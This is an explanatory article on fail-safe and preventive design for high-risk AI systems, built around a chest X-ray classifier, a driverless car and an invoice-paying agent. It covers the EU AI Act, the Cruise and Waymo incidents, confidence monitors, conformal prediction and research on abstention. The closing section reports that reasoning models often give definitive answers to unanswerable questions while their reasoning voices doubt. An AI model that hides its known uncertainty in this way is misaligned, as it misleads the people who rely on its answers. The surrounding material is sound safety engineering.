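# Fail-safe mechanisms and the prevention of harm in high-risk AI systems

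## Hazards, failures and high-risk AI systems

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or badly damage property or the environment. Aircraft, nuclear reactors and railway signals are the classic examples, and engineers have spent decades learning to build them so that they rarely fail and do little harm when they do. This has worked very well in aviation. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a fatality risk for jet airliners of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could take one flight a day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. AI now does part of the work in some safety-critical systems. Fail-safe design means designing such a system so that a failure leaves it in a state that causes no unacceptable harm. A preventive approach acts earlier, on the causes of failure.

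Three AI systems serve as examples throughout. A hospital classifier labels each chest X-ray "clear" or "suspicious", and the hospital sends the suspicious ones to a radiologist the same day and lets the clear ones wait. A driverless car carries passengers with no human help, but only within a limited area or set of conditions, which the engineering body SAE International calls Level 4 automation. The third system is an agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools, accounts or machines rather than only producing text. It reads a company's invoices and can pay them from the company's bank account.

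### From a fault to a harm

Suppose the classifier's developers trained it on X-rays from one make of scanner, and the hospital later buys another make. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates what happens next into steps. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service.

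The fault here is the gap in the training images, which lies dormant until the model receives the first image from the new scanner. The error is a wrong score inside the model. The failure occurs when a patient who has a tumour is recorded as "clear". Many errors don't cause failures, because a score can be somewhat wrong and still produce the right label.

The patient is not yet any worse off, but there is now a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm under certain conditions around it. Here, harm depends on whether anybody looks at the scan again. If a radiologist goes through the clear pile a week later, treatment starts almost on time, but if nobody does, the patient is harmed because the tumour grows for months. The National Academies count physical injury and damage to health, property or the environment as harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine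 Learning*, count an unwanted outcome as harm only if it is serious enough in human terms, which excludes a bad film recommendation.

Severity is how bad the harm is. Avižienis and colleagues define the two ends of the scale by comparing the harm with the system's benefit when it works. The harm is similar in size to the benefit in a minor failure, and orders of magnitude greater, or too great to compare, in a catastrophic one.

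Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hypothetical hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 1,000 show a tumour. Its classifier wrongly labels 5 percent of those 1,000 as clear, which makes 50 errors. A later review finds 40 of them, but the other ten patients are harmed. The risk depends on both the number of patients harmed and how badly each is harmed. The hospital can lower it by using a classifier that misses fewer tumours, or by reviewing the X-rays labelled clear sooner or more carefully.

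No realistic measure brings the ten down to zero. Engineers call what remains the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. The National Academies therefore reject the idea that a system is simply safe or unsafe. They consider a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given setting. That level varies widely. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the public accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year on the roads but only tens in commercial aircraft.

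### Why a learned model fails differently

An engineer can say exactly what a stuck valve should have done, because a specification describes how a working valve behaves. She can also test a thousand valves and measure how long they last.

Because nobody has specified what a tumour looks like in pixels, the classifier's developers collected X-rays that doctors had labelled. They then ran a procedure that adjusted millions of numbers inside the model to make its average loss on those examples small, where the loss is a score for how far an answer is from the correct label. Machine-learning researchers call this average the "empirical risk", which can be confusing because it measures error against the labels rather than the harm an error could cause. A missed tumour and a false alarm can count equally unless the developers weight them differently.

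The labelled examples are the closest thing the model has to a specification, and they are never complete. According to the National Academies, established software safeguards and validation techniques generally do not carry over to models built this way, and some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning. The National Academies also compare the 5 percent error rate considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, with the failure rate of less than one in a billion required of critical subsystems. These figures measure somewhat different things, since a system does not necessarily fail when it mislabels one picture. But the gap is so wide that the National Academies consider it essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. Much of the safety therefore has to come from safeguards around the model.

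A model can also be wrong while reporting high confidence, as Varshney and Alemzadeh explain for classifiers. Training in effect draws a boundary between clear and suspicious cases, and a common measure of confidence is a new case's distance from that boundary. This measure is reasonable where the training data are dense, because the boundary runs through the region where the two kinds of case overlap. Where there are no training examples, the boundary's position depends only on assumptions built into the type of model, so distance from it is a poor guide to whether the classification is correct. For example, if a patient has a rare chest deformity, the scan may resemble nothing in the training set. It may fall far from the boundary on the wrong side, and the model may classify it as "clear" with 99 percent confidence. Avižienis and colleagues would call this an unsignalled failure, because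 the system gives no warning that it has failed.

It would help if a model could recognise unfamiliar inputs, but in 2025, nine years after Varshney and Alemzadeh were writing, the National Academies still listed this as an unsolved problem. It is difficult partly because nobody can say precisely what the training data cover. X-rays contain so many pixels that, compared pixel by pixel, every image is far from every other, including those the model handles well. Small deliberate changes to an input can also cause errors. In one well-known demonstration, a change too slight to see led an image classifier to label a school bus an ostrich. Engineers cannot find the gaps by inspecting a large model either, because the numbers inside it are so hard to interpret.

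The paying agent can also cause harm when every component works as its builders intended. If somebody sends the company a forged invoice with a real supplier's name, a plausible amount and a new account number, the agent may read the invoice correctly, match it to an open order and pay the forger. The car industry has a separate standard for this kind of hazard, ISO 21448, which covers systems that operate as intended but encounter either foreseeable misuse or a situation beyond their abilities.

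The payment was a failure by the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, because they judge a service against what the system is for, not against its written specification. The fault lay in the specification, which omitted a check on changed account numbers. They acknowledge that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and may dispute whether it was one. Instructions to agents make this problem worse, because an instruction such as "Clear the overdue invoices" leaves a great deal unsaid.

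### Two meanings of "high-risk"

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It defines "high-risk" as a legal category with an accompanying list, and a system can fall into that category in two ways.

An AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act because of its use or because of its connection to a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, marking exams, triage of emergency patients, asylum decisions, and safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. A provider can keep a listed system out of the category by showing that it poses no significant risk of harm. A system also counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain European safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside assessment. Annex I lists these laws in two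 sections, and much depends on which section covers the product.

Medical devices are in Section A, where the Act's duties apply directly, so the hospital classifier must meet them if device law requires an outside assessment. Motor vehicles are in Section B, so most of the Act's own duties do not apply to the driverless car. The Act leaves nearly all the requirements to vehicle law, which is to adopt corresponding ones later. The paying agent is on neither list, and paying a bill is not a high-risk use, although scoring a person's credit is.

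The duties include a risk management process, and they respond to several weaknesses of learned models, such as unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack. Recital 75 of the EU AI Act mentions fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system interrupt its operation safely.

None of these duties is binding yet. Those for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

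A grace period also applies. If a maker lawfully puts the first unit of a classifier on the market in July 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hospital could therefore spend years using a scan reader that is legally high-risk but exempt from the high-risk rules.

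The other meaning of "high-risk" concerns catastrophe. It applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The worry is that such a model might do extreme harm or help someone do it, for instance by attacking a power grid or making a biological weapon. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate set of rules, which have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS. The two meanings overlap very little. A tool that sorts job applications is legally high-risk, though nobody expects it to cause a catastrophe. Power alone does not make a model legally high-risk, but a powerful model can become part of a high-risk system if somebody builds it into a hiring tool.

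Risk in this second sense is also much harder to estimate. The ten harmed patients were counted, and a real hospital could make a similar count, but no such record exists for catastrophes from AI models. Varshney and Alemzadeh use "risk" only when the probabilities are known, and "epistemic uncertainty" when they are unknown because of missing knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. By that standard, most of what people call catastrophic risk from AI is uncertainty. They acknowledge that some decision theorists reject the distinction and would assign a probability to everything. In practice, several developers have tied their safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said stronger safeguards are required.

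### Before, during and after an accident

Suppose the hospital in the X-ray case installs the new scanner in January. On 3 March the classifier marks a scan with a tumour as clear. The patient returns in September, seriously ill.

Prevention covers whatever could have stopped the false label before 3 March. The developers could have added images from the new scanner to the training set, or the hospital could have tested the classifier on a few hundred scans with known diagnoses before relying on it. Mitigation covers the months after 3 March, when the label is already wrong and the aim is to prevent or limit harm from the hazard. A weekly second reading of the scans labelled clear would do this, and so would telling patients to return if a cough persists. Recovery comes afterwards, when the hospital goes back to human readers and recalls everyone it has scanned since January, and the developers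 repair the model.

Avižienis and colleagues observe that computer engineers usually correct the underlying fault only after they have restored the service. A system that is running again may therefore still contain the fault that made it fail.

Prevention mostly lowers the probability of harm and mitigation mostly lowers its severity, but which term applies to a safeguard depends on the event in question. The weekly second reading, for example, mitigates a false label and so prevents a tumour from going untreated. Naming the event that a safeguard is supposed to prevent clears up much of the confusion about whether it is "preventive".

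The time available for mitigation varies greatly between the three systems. The hospital has months. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so if it fails to register a pedestrian there may be only a second or two in which to act, and recovery is impossible if the pedestrian dies. The paying agent causes a loss almost at once, when the money leaves the account, but recovery may be complete if the bank can reverse the transfer. Varshney and Alemzadeh conclude that handing a doubtful case to a human works only where there is time for it. When there are only milliseconds, they consider only automatic mechanisms feasible, such as the dead man's switch on a train, which stops the train without waiting for anyone to decide.

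## What fail-safe means

When a fail-safe system fails, it goes into a safe state, which is a condition the system can reach and stay in without causing unacceptable harm. It may fail often, as long as it reaches a safe state each time. *Fail-safe Systems*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, requires the system to be at least as safe after any component failure as it was in normal operation. Working engineers usually promise less. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, limits the requirement to a specified class of credible failures. A claim that a system is fail-safe therefore means little unless its makers specify which failures the claim covers.

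### Signals and brakes

The idea developed in railway signalling in the late nineteenth century. In one common type of signal, a signalman pulls a wire to raise an arm, and a raised arm means the line is clear. If the wire breaks, the arm falls to horizontal under its own weight, and horizontal means stop. The next train is delayed, but it doesn't run into the one ahead, even if nobody has noticed the broken wire.

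Air brakes work on the same principle. On a train, pressure in a pipe running its full length holds the brakes off. If a carriage breaks loose, the pipe comes apart, the pressure drops, and air stored on each carriage pushes the brakes on. The train therefore needs constant pressure to keep moving. Lorries use strong springs instead of stored air to apply the brakes. Engineers call this arrangement "de-energise-to-safe".

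A signal could instead keep its arm up until a sensor detects the broken wire and a motor lowers the arm. The sensor, its cable, the control logic, the power supply and the motor would then all have to work. If each works 99 percent of the time and they fail independently, the whole system works about 95 percent of the time. A power cut could also disable several of them together. Similarly, if current always flows through an alarm circuit, cutting the wire sets off the alarm, but if current flows only during an emergency, a cut wire goes unnoticed until the alarm fails to sound in one.

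The passive design is stronger for this reason, but it only protects against failures that cut the power or pressure. If ice holds the arm in the raised position, the signal shows "clear" whatever the signalman does. Learned models mostly fail like the frozen arm. For example, a classifier can mislabel a tumour while it has full power and produces its answers on time.

Software engineers can still get part of the benefit by making permission expire. A watchdog timer, for example, resets a processor if the software stops responding within a set interval. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* describes a scheme in which a hazardous operation needs a permit, and the protection system withdraws the permit when it can no longer guarantee protection. The company with the paying agent could similarly require a separate program to renew the agent's access to the bank every five minutes. If that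 program crashes, the access expires and payments stop. But if the agent approves a forged invoice while it has access, the money still goes out. Catching that kind of error takes a monitor that examines the agent's actions while it runs.

### Related designs

A fail-safe design leaves a hazard in place and controls what happens when something breaks, whereas an inherently safe design removes the hazard. Varshney and Alemzadeh's example of inherently safe design is an airship without hydrogen, which needs no equipment to stop hydrogen from igniting.

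A fault-tolerant system keeps working after a part fails, usually because it has spares. Fault tolerance alone doesn't determine what happens when the spares run out. Some aircraft systems are designed for that case too. Three identical units do the same calculation, and the control logic ignores a unit whose result differs from the other two. If a second unit fails, the two remaining results differ and the logic can't identify the correct one, so the system disconnects itself and hands over control.

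Engineers make a system fail-operational when stopping would itself be dangerous. An aircraft over the ocean has to keep flying after an engine fails, so it has another engine with its own fuel feed and controls. Definitions vary on how much function the system must keep. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) reserves "fail-operational" for systems that keep their full performance and uses "fail-degradation" for those that continue with reduced performance, though it notes that the two can overlap. Safety usually depends on keeping the essential function, which an airliner does if it can still reach an airport on one engine.

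When a barrier or check stops working, it is "fail-closed" if it blocks everything and "fail-open" if it lets everything through. Either can be the safe choice. A valve on a gas pipe should probably close when it loses power, while a valve that supplies cooling water should probably open.

Choosing a fail-safe default for an electric door lock can be difficult because fire safety and security require opposite responses to a power cut. One kind of lock uses a magnet that holds the door shut only while current flows, so a power cut releases it. People can then escape from a fire and firefighters can get in, but so can a burglar who cuts the power. Another kind needs current to open, so a power cut keeps the burglar out but may trap people inside. Making the lock more reliable doesn't remove this conflict. Builders often address it with a lock that stays shut from outside and a mechanical handle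 that always opens from inside.

A program that screens requests for patient records raises the same difficulty. If it fails closed, nobody can snoop through the records while it is down, but an emergency doctor can't find out what an unconscious patient is allergic to. If it fails open, the doctor can look up the allergies, but anyone else who requests the records can see them too.

### What a safe state requires

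A designer who relies on a safe state assumes that one exists, that the system can reach it in time from wherever the failure happens, and that the state stays safe once the system is no longer working.

A safe fallback doesn't always exist. *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation* (2024) proposes checking every command to an industrial plant against an agreed protocol and replacing any command that violates it with a fail-safe one. The paper concedes that some plants may have no such fail-safe command. Its method also assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which may be false for a process that needs constant adjustment. As an alternative, the paper suggests alerting an operator, who brings the plant to a safe state by hand.

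Reaching the safe state can also be hard. A drone inspecting an underground mine can't switch off when it loses its radio signal, because it would fall. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which the drone instead retraces its path and lands, without GPS. The hazards on the way include hitting people or equipment and, in the worst case, causing a fire or an explosion. The drone's sensing and flight control therefore have to keep working after the signal is lost.

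A safe state may not last. Stored air holds a parked train's brakes on, but it leaks away over time, so the train also needs handbrakes.

Suppose a driverless car's main computer fails at 108 kilometres an hour, or 30 metres a second. Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared stops the car in 10 seconds and 150 metres, but leaves it stationary in a lane where other drivers are approaching at 30 metres a second. The hard shoulder would be a better place to stop, but the car has to find a gap in the traffic and steer through it to get there. To be fail-safe, the car must therefore first be fail-operational, meaning that a backup computer keeps the sensors, steering and brakes working until it reaches the shoulder, which takes perhaps half a minute.

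There may also be no shoulder, as in many tunnels and roadworks. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

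The hospital classifier looks much easier. If it stops producing labels, the hospital can send every scan to a radiologist, as it did before it had a classifier, and a delay of a few hours rarely matters. But the software has to send them there. If it treats a missing label as "not suspicious", the scan is filed with the clear ones and nobody looks at it. The hospital should let a scan wait only if the classifier has labelled it "clear", just as a signalman has to pull the wire before a train may pass.

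Staffing determines how long the hospital's safe state lasts. The hypothetical hospital takes 100,000 X-rays a year, or about 274 a day. Suppose the classifier normally marks one in ten as suspicious, and the hospital has cut its radiologists' hours to match, so they can read only about 27 a day. During an outage, the other 247 go unread each day. After ten days, almost 2,500 patients are waiting, some of them with tumours, and a fallback that was safe on the first morning has become a hazard.

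Suppose the company asks the agent to move the records of 4,000 suppliers from an old database table to a new one, and the agent crashes after 1,700. If the nightly payment run reads only the new table, it misses 2,300 suppliers. If it reads both tables, and the agent has copied records without deleting the originals, it may pay 1,700 suppliers twice. The half-finished move does no harm until the payment run starts at midnight, and then it causes trouble even though nobody has touched the tables since the crash.

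Database engineers handle this well with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect all at once or not at all. The old records stay in force until the agent sends a final command to commit the changes. If the agent stops before then, the database discards the unfinished work and so reaches a safe state without the agent's help. But a transaction in one database can't recall a bank transfer or an email. An agent that works across several systems may have no safe stopping point halfway through unless its designers create one, for instance by suspending payments until the whole move is complete.

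### Cruise and Waymo

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) recounts.

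Pulling over is normally a better response to a collision than standing in a traffic lane. The roadside may well have been a safe place to stop, but the car couldn't get there without injuring her further. The right choice depended on knowing where she was. Such knowledge is less reliable after a collision, because the impact may have damaged the sensors or moved something out of their view.

Waymo's cars had nearly the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when many of them stopped and stayed where they were. A fire at an electricity substation had cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and it says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car occasionally requests confirmation from a person at a remote centre before it goes. So many cars sent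 requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives another cause, a mobile network failure that cut cars off from the company.

Waymo told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its entire fleet. Cyprus Mail put that fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or at least 35 for each person. This can work well when cars need help at different times, but in a blackout hundreds may need it in the same hour.

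At 5:46 that evening, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. The pause stopped new trips but didn't by itself clear the streets. At 8:24 p.m., the chief executive told the mayor that her staff had cleared all the locations before seven.

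The official accounts agree on the kind of harm but leave its extent unclear. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, one of them delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes. CBS News describes the 63 as cars stopped in intersections. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* puts the Bay Area fleet at just over 800, so the SFCTA figure may count stoppages rather than cars. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, acknowledged in a filing to the state regulator that San Francisco's records can't fully show how the cars affected the emergency response.

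A safe state has to be safe for the people around the system as well as its users, and for as many copies of the system as may enter it together. A stationary car with its hazard lights on is very safe for its passenger but a hazard to a patient in an ambulance behind it. A designer who tests one car at a time, on a street where everything else works, could easily miss this.

Experts disagreed about the remedy. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that regulators had caused the trouble by requiring one. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted federal rules for remote operations, including backup for catastrophic failures. CBS News reports that most cars did pull over and park that night, which gives Riggs some support. But the two proposals are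 compatible, because a car that can clear a junction alone may still need a person's help afterwards. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars were again part of a gridlock in the city, during the holiday celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies.

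### What the standard and the law ask for

IEEE 7009-2024, a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, has been available since July 2024. IEEE (2024) describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, intended for developers, users and regulators. Wallace, who chairs the working group but was not writing on IEEE's behalf, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. Like other IEEE standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.

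Fail-safe design, as IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* describes it, mainly requires designers to verify the fail-safe component itself. They have to show that it works under every fault in the intended fault model, the set of faults they assume can occur. This is sensible because a backup may sit unused for years, and without verification nobody will know whether it works until they need it.

The fault model is the weak point of a fail-safe design. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), which describes a draft of the standard, attributes failures to worn components, environmental stresses and a system's inadequate model of its environment. Engineers can list the parts that wear out, but the situations a system will misunderstand are much harder to list because its designers may have overlooked the same ones.

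The original plan was also more ambitious. In its 2017 project request, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, IEEE promised procedures for measuring and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. Such a scale would have let a city compare how safely two companies' robotaxis fail, but IEEE's published summary of the standard doesn't mention one. The working group is now drafting an extension on how to intervene when a system in operation behaves abnormally.

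The EU AI Act uses the term more narrowly. Recital 75 gives, as one example of a technical solution, "fail-safe plans" that interrupt a system when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties of their own.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and it gives fail-safe plans as an example of technical redundancy. This is a little odd, because redundancy usually keeps a system running, while the recital is about interrupting it. A provider could reasonably read the two together as permission either to keep the system running or to interrupt it. For the hospital classifier, an interruption is enough if the scans then go to a radiologist. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so the provider has to work out what a safe interruption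 would be and defend the answer.

### Four strategies for machine learning

Varshney and Alemzadeh asked in 2016 what established engineering could offer machine learning. They started from four strategies that Möller and Hansson had found across many engineering fields: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail (their term for fail-safe design) and procedural safeguards.

For inherently safe design, they recommend using models that people can read and removing inputs that have no causal connection with the outcome. One of their examples is a model for predicting which IBM employees would resign. Because its rules were readable, the researchers saw that it relied partly on contracts that had tied staff to IBM for a fixed time after it bought their company, a pattern that would not hold in future. They don't count explaining a complicated model afterwards as inherently safe, because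 the explanation is not the rule that the model actually uses.

A safety reserve in a bridge is the gap between the load it was built to carry and the load that would break it. In machine learning, a safety reserve allows for conditions θ that the developers can't be sure of, such as which scanner took the image. R(h, θ) is the expected loss of model h under θ, and B(θ) is the lowest loss any model could achieve if the developers knew θ in advance. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, while a robust method minimizes the largest value of R(h, θ) / B(θ) across conditions, so that the loss is never far above the lowest achievable. Developers can also use the difference between the two losses instead of the ratio.

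Suppose that 95 percent of a hospital's scans come from an old scanner and 5 percent from a new one, and that the best achievable losses are 2 percent and 4 percent.

| | Loss, old scanner | Loss, new scanner | Average loss | Largest ratio to the best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 12% | 2.5% | 3 |
| Model B | 3% | 5% | 3.1% | 1.5 |

Ordinary training selects model A, while the robust method selects model B. With model B, the hospital gives up a little accuracy on most patients to avoid a large loss on a few. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad the errors are and how certain the 95 percent figure is. The method protects only against conditions the developers included in θ, so an unanticipated third scanner could still cause harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh apply the same reasoning to fairness, where a developer might cap the expected harm to a protected group at 5/4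 of that to everyone else.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the model, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh also include interfaces that help non-specialists avoid mistakes in choosing training data or setting up tests. They favour publishing the data along with the code, because a learned model's behaviour depends on both.

Their version of safe fail is the reject option, in which the model gives no answer, usually because its confidence is low, and a person takes the case. Confidence is unreliable where training examples are scarce, so they advise sending any rare combination of features to a person, even when the model's confidence is high. The IBM project sent a person the case of an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled nobody else in the data.

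The reject option is weaker than the railway signal because the model, or a program around it, must first detect that a case is doubtful or rare. This may be simple with a few dozen facts about an employee, but it is still an unsolved problem with the pixels of an X-ray. A person who takes over also needs a workable alternative. In robotic surgery, the team can switch to conventional instruments, restart the robot or postpone the operation. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that patients have suffered interrupted procedures and minor injuries despite such mechanisms, often because an instrument malfunction combined with the surgeon's actions or the patient's medical history.

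## Detecting failure and falling back

A learned model can fail without losing power, so most fail-safes for AI have to be active, unlike the passive railway signal. A monitor must first detect the failure, and then a fallback, meaning a simpler or more restricted mode, must take over. If the monitor detects 90 percent of failures and the fallback succeeds in 95 percent of those cases, together they handle only about 86 percent of failures.

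### What a monitor can check

A monitor can check whether an input resembles the training data. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, describe two tests. Under the density principle, a monitor accepts a case only if it lies close to the training examples. Under the local fit principle, it accepts a case only if the model was accurate on the training examples nearby, which can expose a kind of scan that is common in the training data but that the model often misreads. Both tests need a measure of closeness, and comparing raw pixels works poorly. Developers therefore usually compare the model's internal summaries of the images, but a summary may leave out the feature that makes a scan unusual.

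Another common monitor checks whether the model's confidence reaches a set minimum. A classifier computes a raw score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). Raw scores of 3 for "clear" and 1 for "suspicious" become 88 percent and 12 percent. If the hospital sets the minimum at 95 percent, a scan with these scores goes to a radiologist. The probabilities across the model's labels always add up to 100 percent, so the classifier divides them between "clear" and "suspicious" even when the image is a photograph of a cat.

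Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, lists ways to measure misplaced confidence, such as the error rate among predictions that a model gives with 99 percent certainty. Developers can reduce exaggerated confidence by dividing the raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They choose the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on a set of test cases. With a constant of 2, the 88 percent above becomes 73 percent. But the correction is reliable only for cases like those in the test set.

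A more careful estimate comes from running the model many times with random parts of it switched off and measuring how much the outputs differ. This is slow: *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) cites a version for a steering model that needs 128 runs per estimate. If each run took 10 milliseconds and they ran in sequence, a car at 30 metres a second would travel 38 metres before the estimate was ready. Mohseni and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict the steering model's errors, but that model can also be wrong about situations unlike those in its training data.

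For an agent, a fixed limit on its actions is often more dependable, because it can be enforced without judging the model's reasoning. The company could let its agent pay only account numbers on an approved list, and no more than $20,000 a day. The list would block the forged invoice with the new account number. The daily cap wouldn't detect a wrong payment to an approved account, but it would limit the loss. Such limits take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the AI company's coding agent, describes a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

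Engineers extend the watchdog timer with heartbeats, regular signals a component sends to show it is still running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) suggests combining heartbeats with checks that incoming data fall within a reasonable range, so that a bad sensor doesn't mislead the monitor. An agent can also keep running without making progress, for instance by repeating a failed database query, so its builders may want to cap the number of steps as well as the time.

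### Abstention and its price

A system abstains when it uses the reject option to pass a case on instead of answering it. Let g(x) equal 1 when the system accepts case x and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the probability that g(x) = 1, or the share of cases the system answers. The error rate on accepted cases is the probability that the answer is wrong, given that g(x) = 1. A stricter confidence threshold usually lowers both coverage and this error rate.

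Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 scans and gets 40 wrong. Coverage is 100 percent and the error rate is 4 percent. If the hospital sends the 200 least confident cases to radiologists, and these include 30 of the errors, coverage falls to 80 percent and the error rate on accepted cases falls to 10 in 800, or 1.25 percent. At 274 scans a day, the radiologists would have to read up to 55 scans in addition to the 27 suspicious ones they already read.

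Conformal prediction sets the threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The hospital takes 999 scans with known diagnoses that the model didn't train on. For each scan, it computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label, so a high score means the model did badly. It sorts the scores and finds the 950th smallest, which might be 0.7. For a new scan, it keeps every label whose score is at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 30 percent. If the model assigns 88 percent to "clear" and 12 percent to the other label, only "clear" remains. If the split is 60 and 40 percent, both labels remain and the scan goes to a radiologist.

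The set of labels kept for a new scan, C(X), contains the correct label Y with a probability of at least 95 percent. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new scan comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 950 at least 95 percent of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model keeps both labels more often, which gives the radiologists more work.

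The guarantee is an average over all scans, and only 1 percent of the hospital's scans show a tumour. A procedure that left "suspicious" out of the set for every tumour scan could therefore still include the correct label 99 percent of the time. The hospital can fix this by calibrating separately on tumour scans, but collecting 999 of them would take about a year.

The proof also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case are equally probable in any order. A new scanner breaks this assumption. If scores on its images run higher, the set omits the correct label more than 5 percent of the time, and the calculation does not detect the problem. Agents also break the assumption, because each action changes the situation for the next one. The National Academies observe more generally that statistical guarantees for machine learning rest on assumptions that are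 violated in practice. Conformal prediction is therefore most useful where conditions are stable or the hospital can recalibrate often, and it needs a separate monitor for change.

### How well language models abstain

A language model can abstain by writing that it doesn't know or that the question lacks a necessary fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had false premises, and others were maths problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary information. The main measure, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a medical set. Another language model marked the responses and was right on 88 percent of a hand-checked sample, so small differences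 between models mean little.

Increasing model size hardly improved abstention, which was about the same for versions of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training for step-by-step reasoning made it worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built from, even in maths and science. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers biases models towards answering definitively.

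The reasoning text often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. A monitor could search the reasoning text for doubts, but it would also flag good answers. When Kirichenko and colleagues included that text in the marking, precision fell, meaning that a larger share of the apparent abstentions were on answerable questions.

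Most of those models are now old, but newer ones have similar weaknesses. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports tests of six models on 6,069 pairs of an image and a robot instruction. The models abstained in 41.3 percent of cases where the object in the instruction was missing, but in only 2.6 percent where the instruction could have meant more than one object. Within OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning effort again reduced abstention. *PhantomBench* (2026) offers evidence that a model's behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones, so artificial test questions may still be informative.

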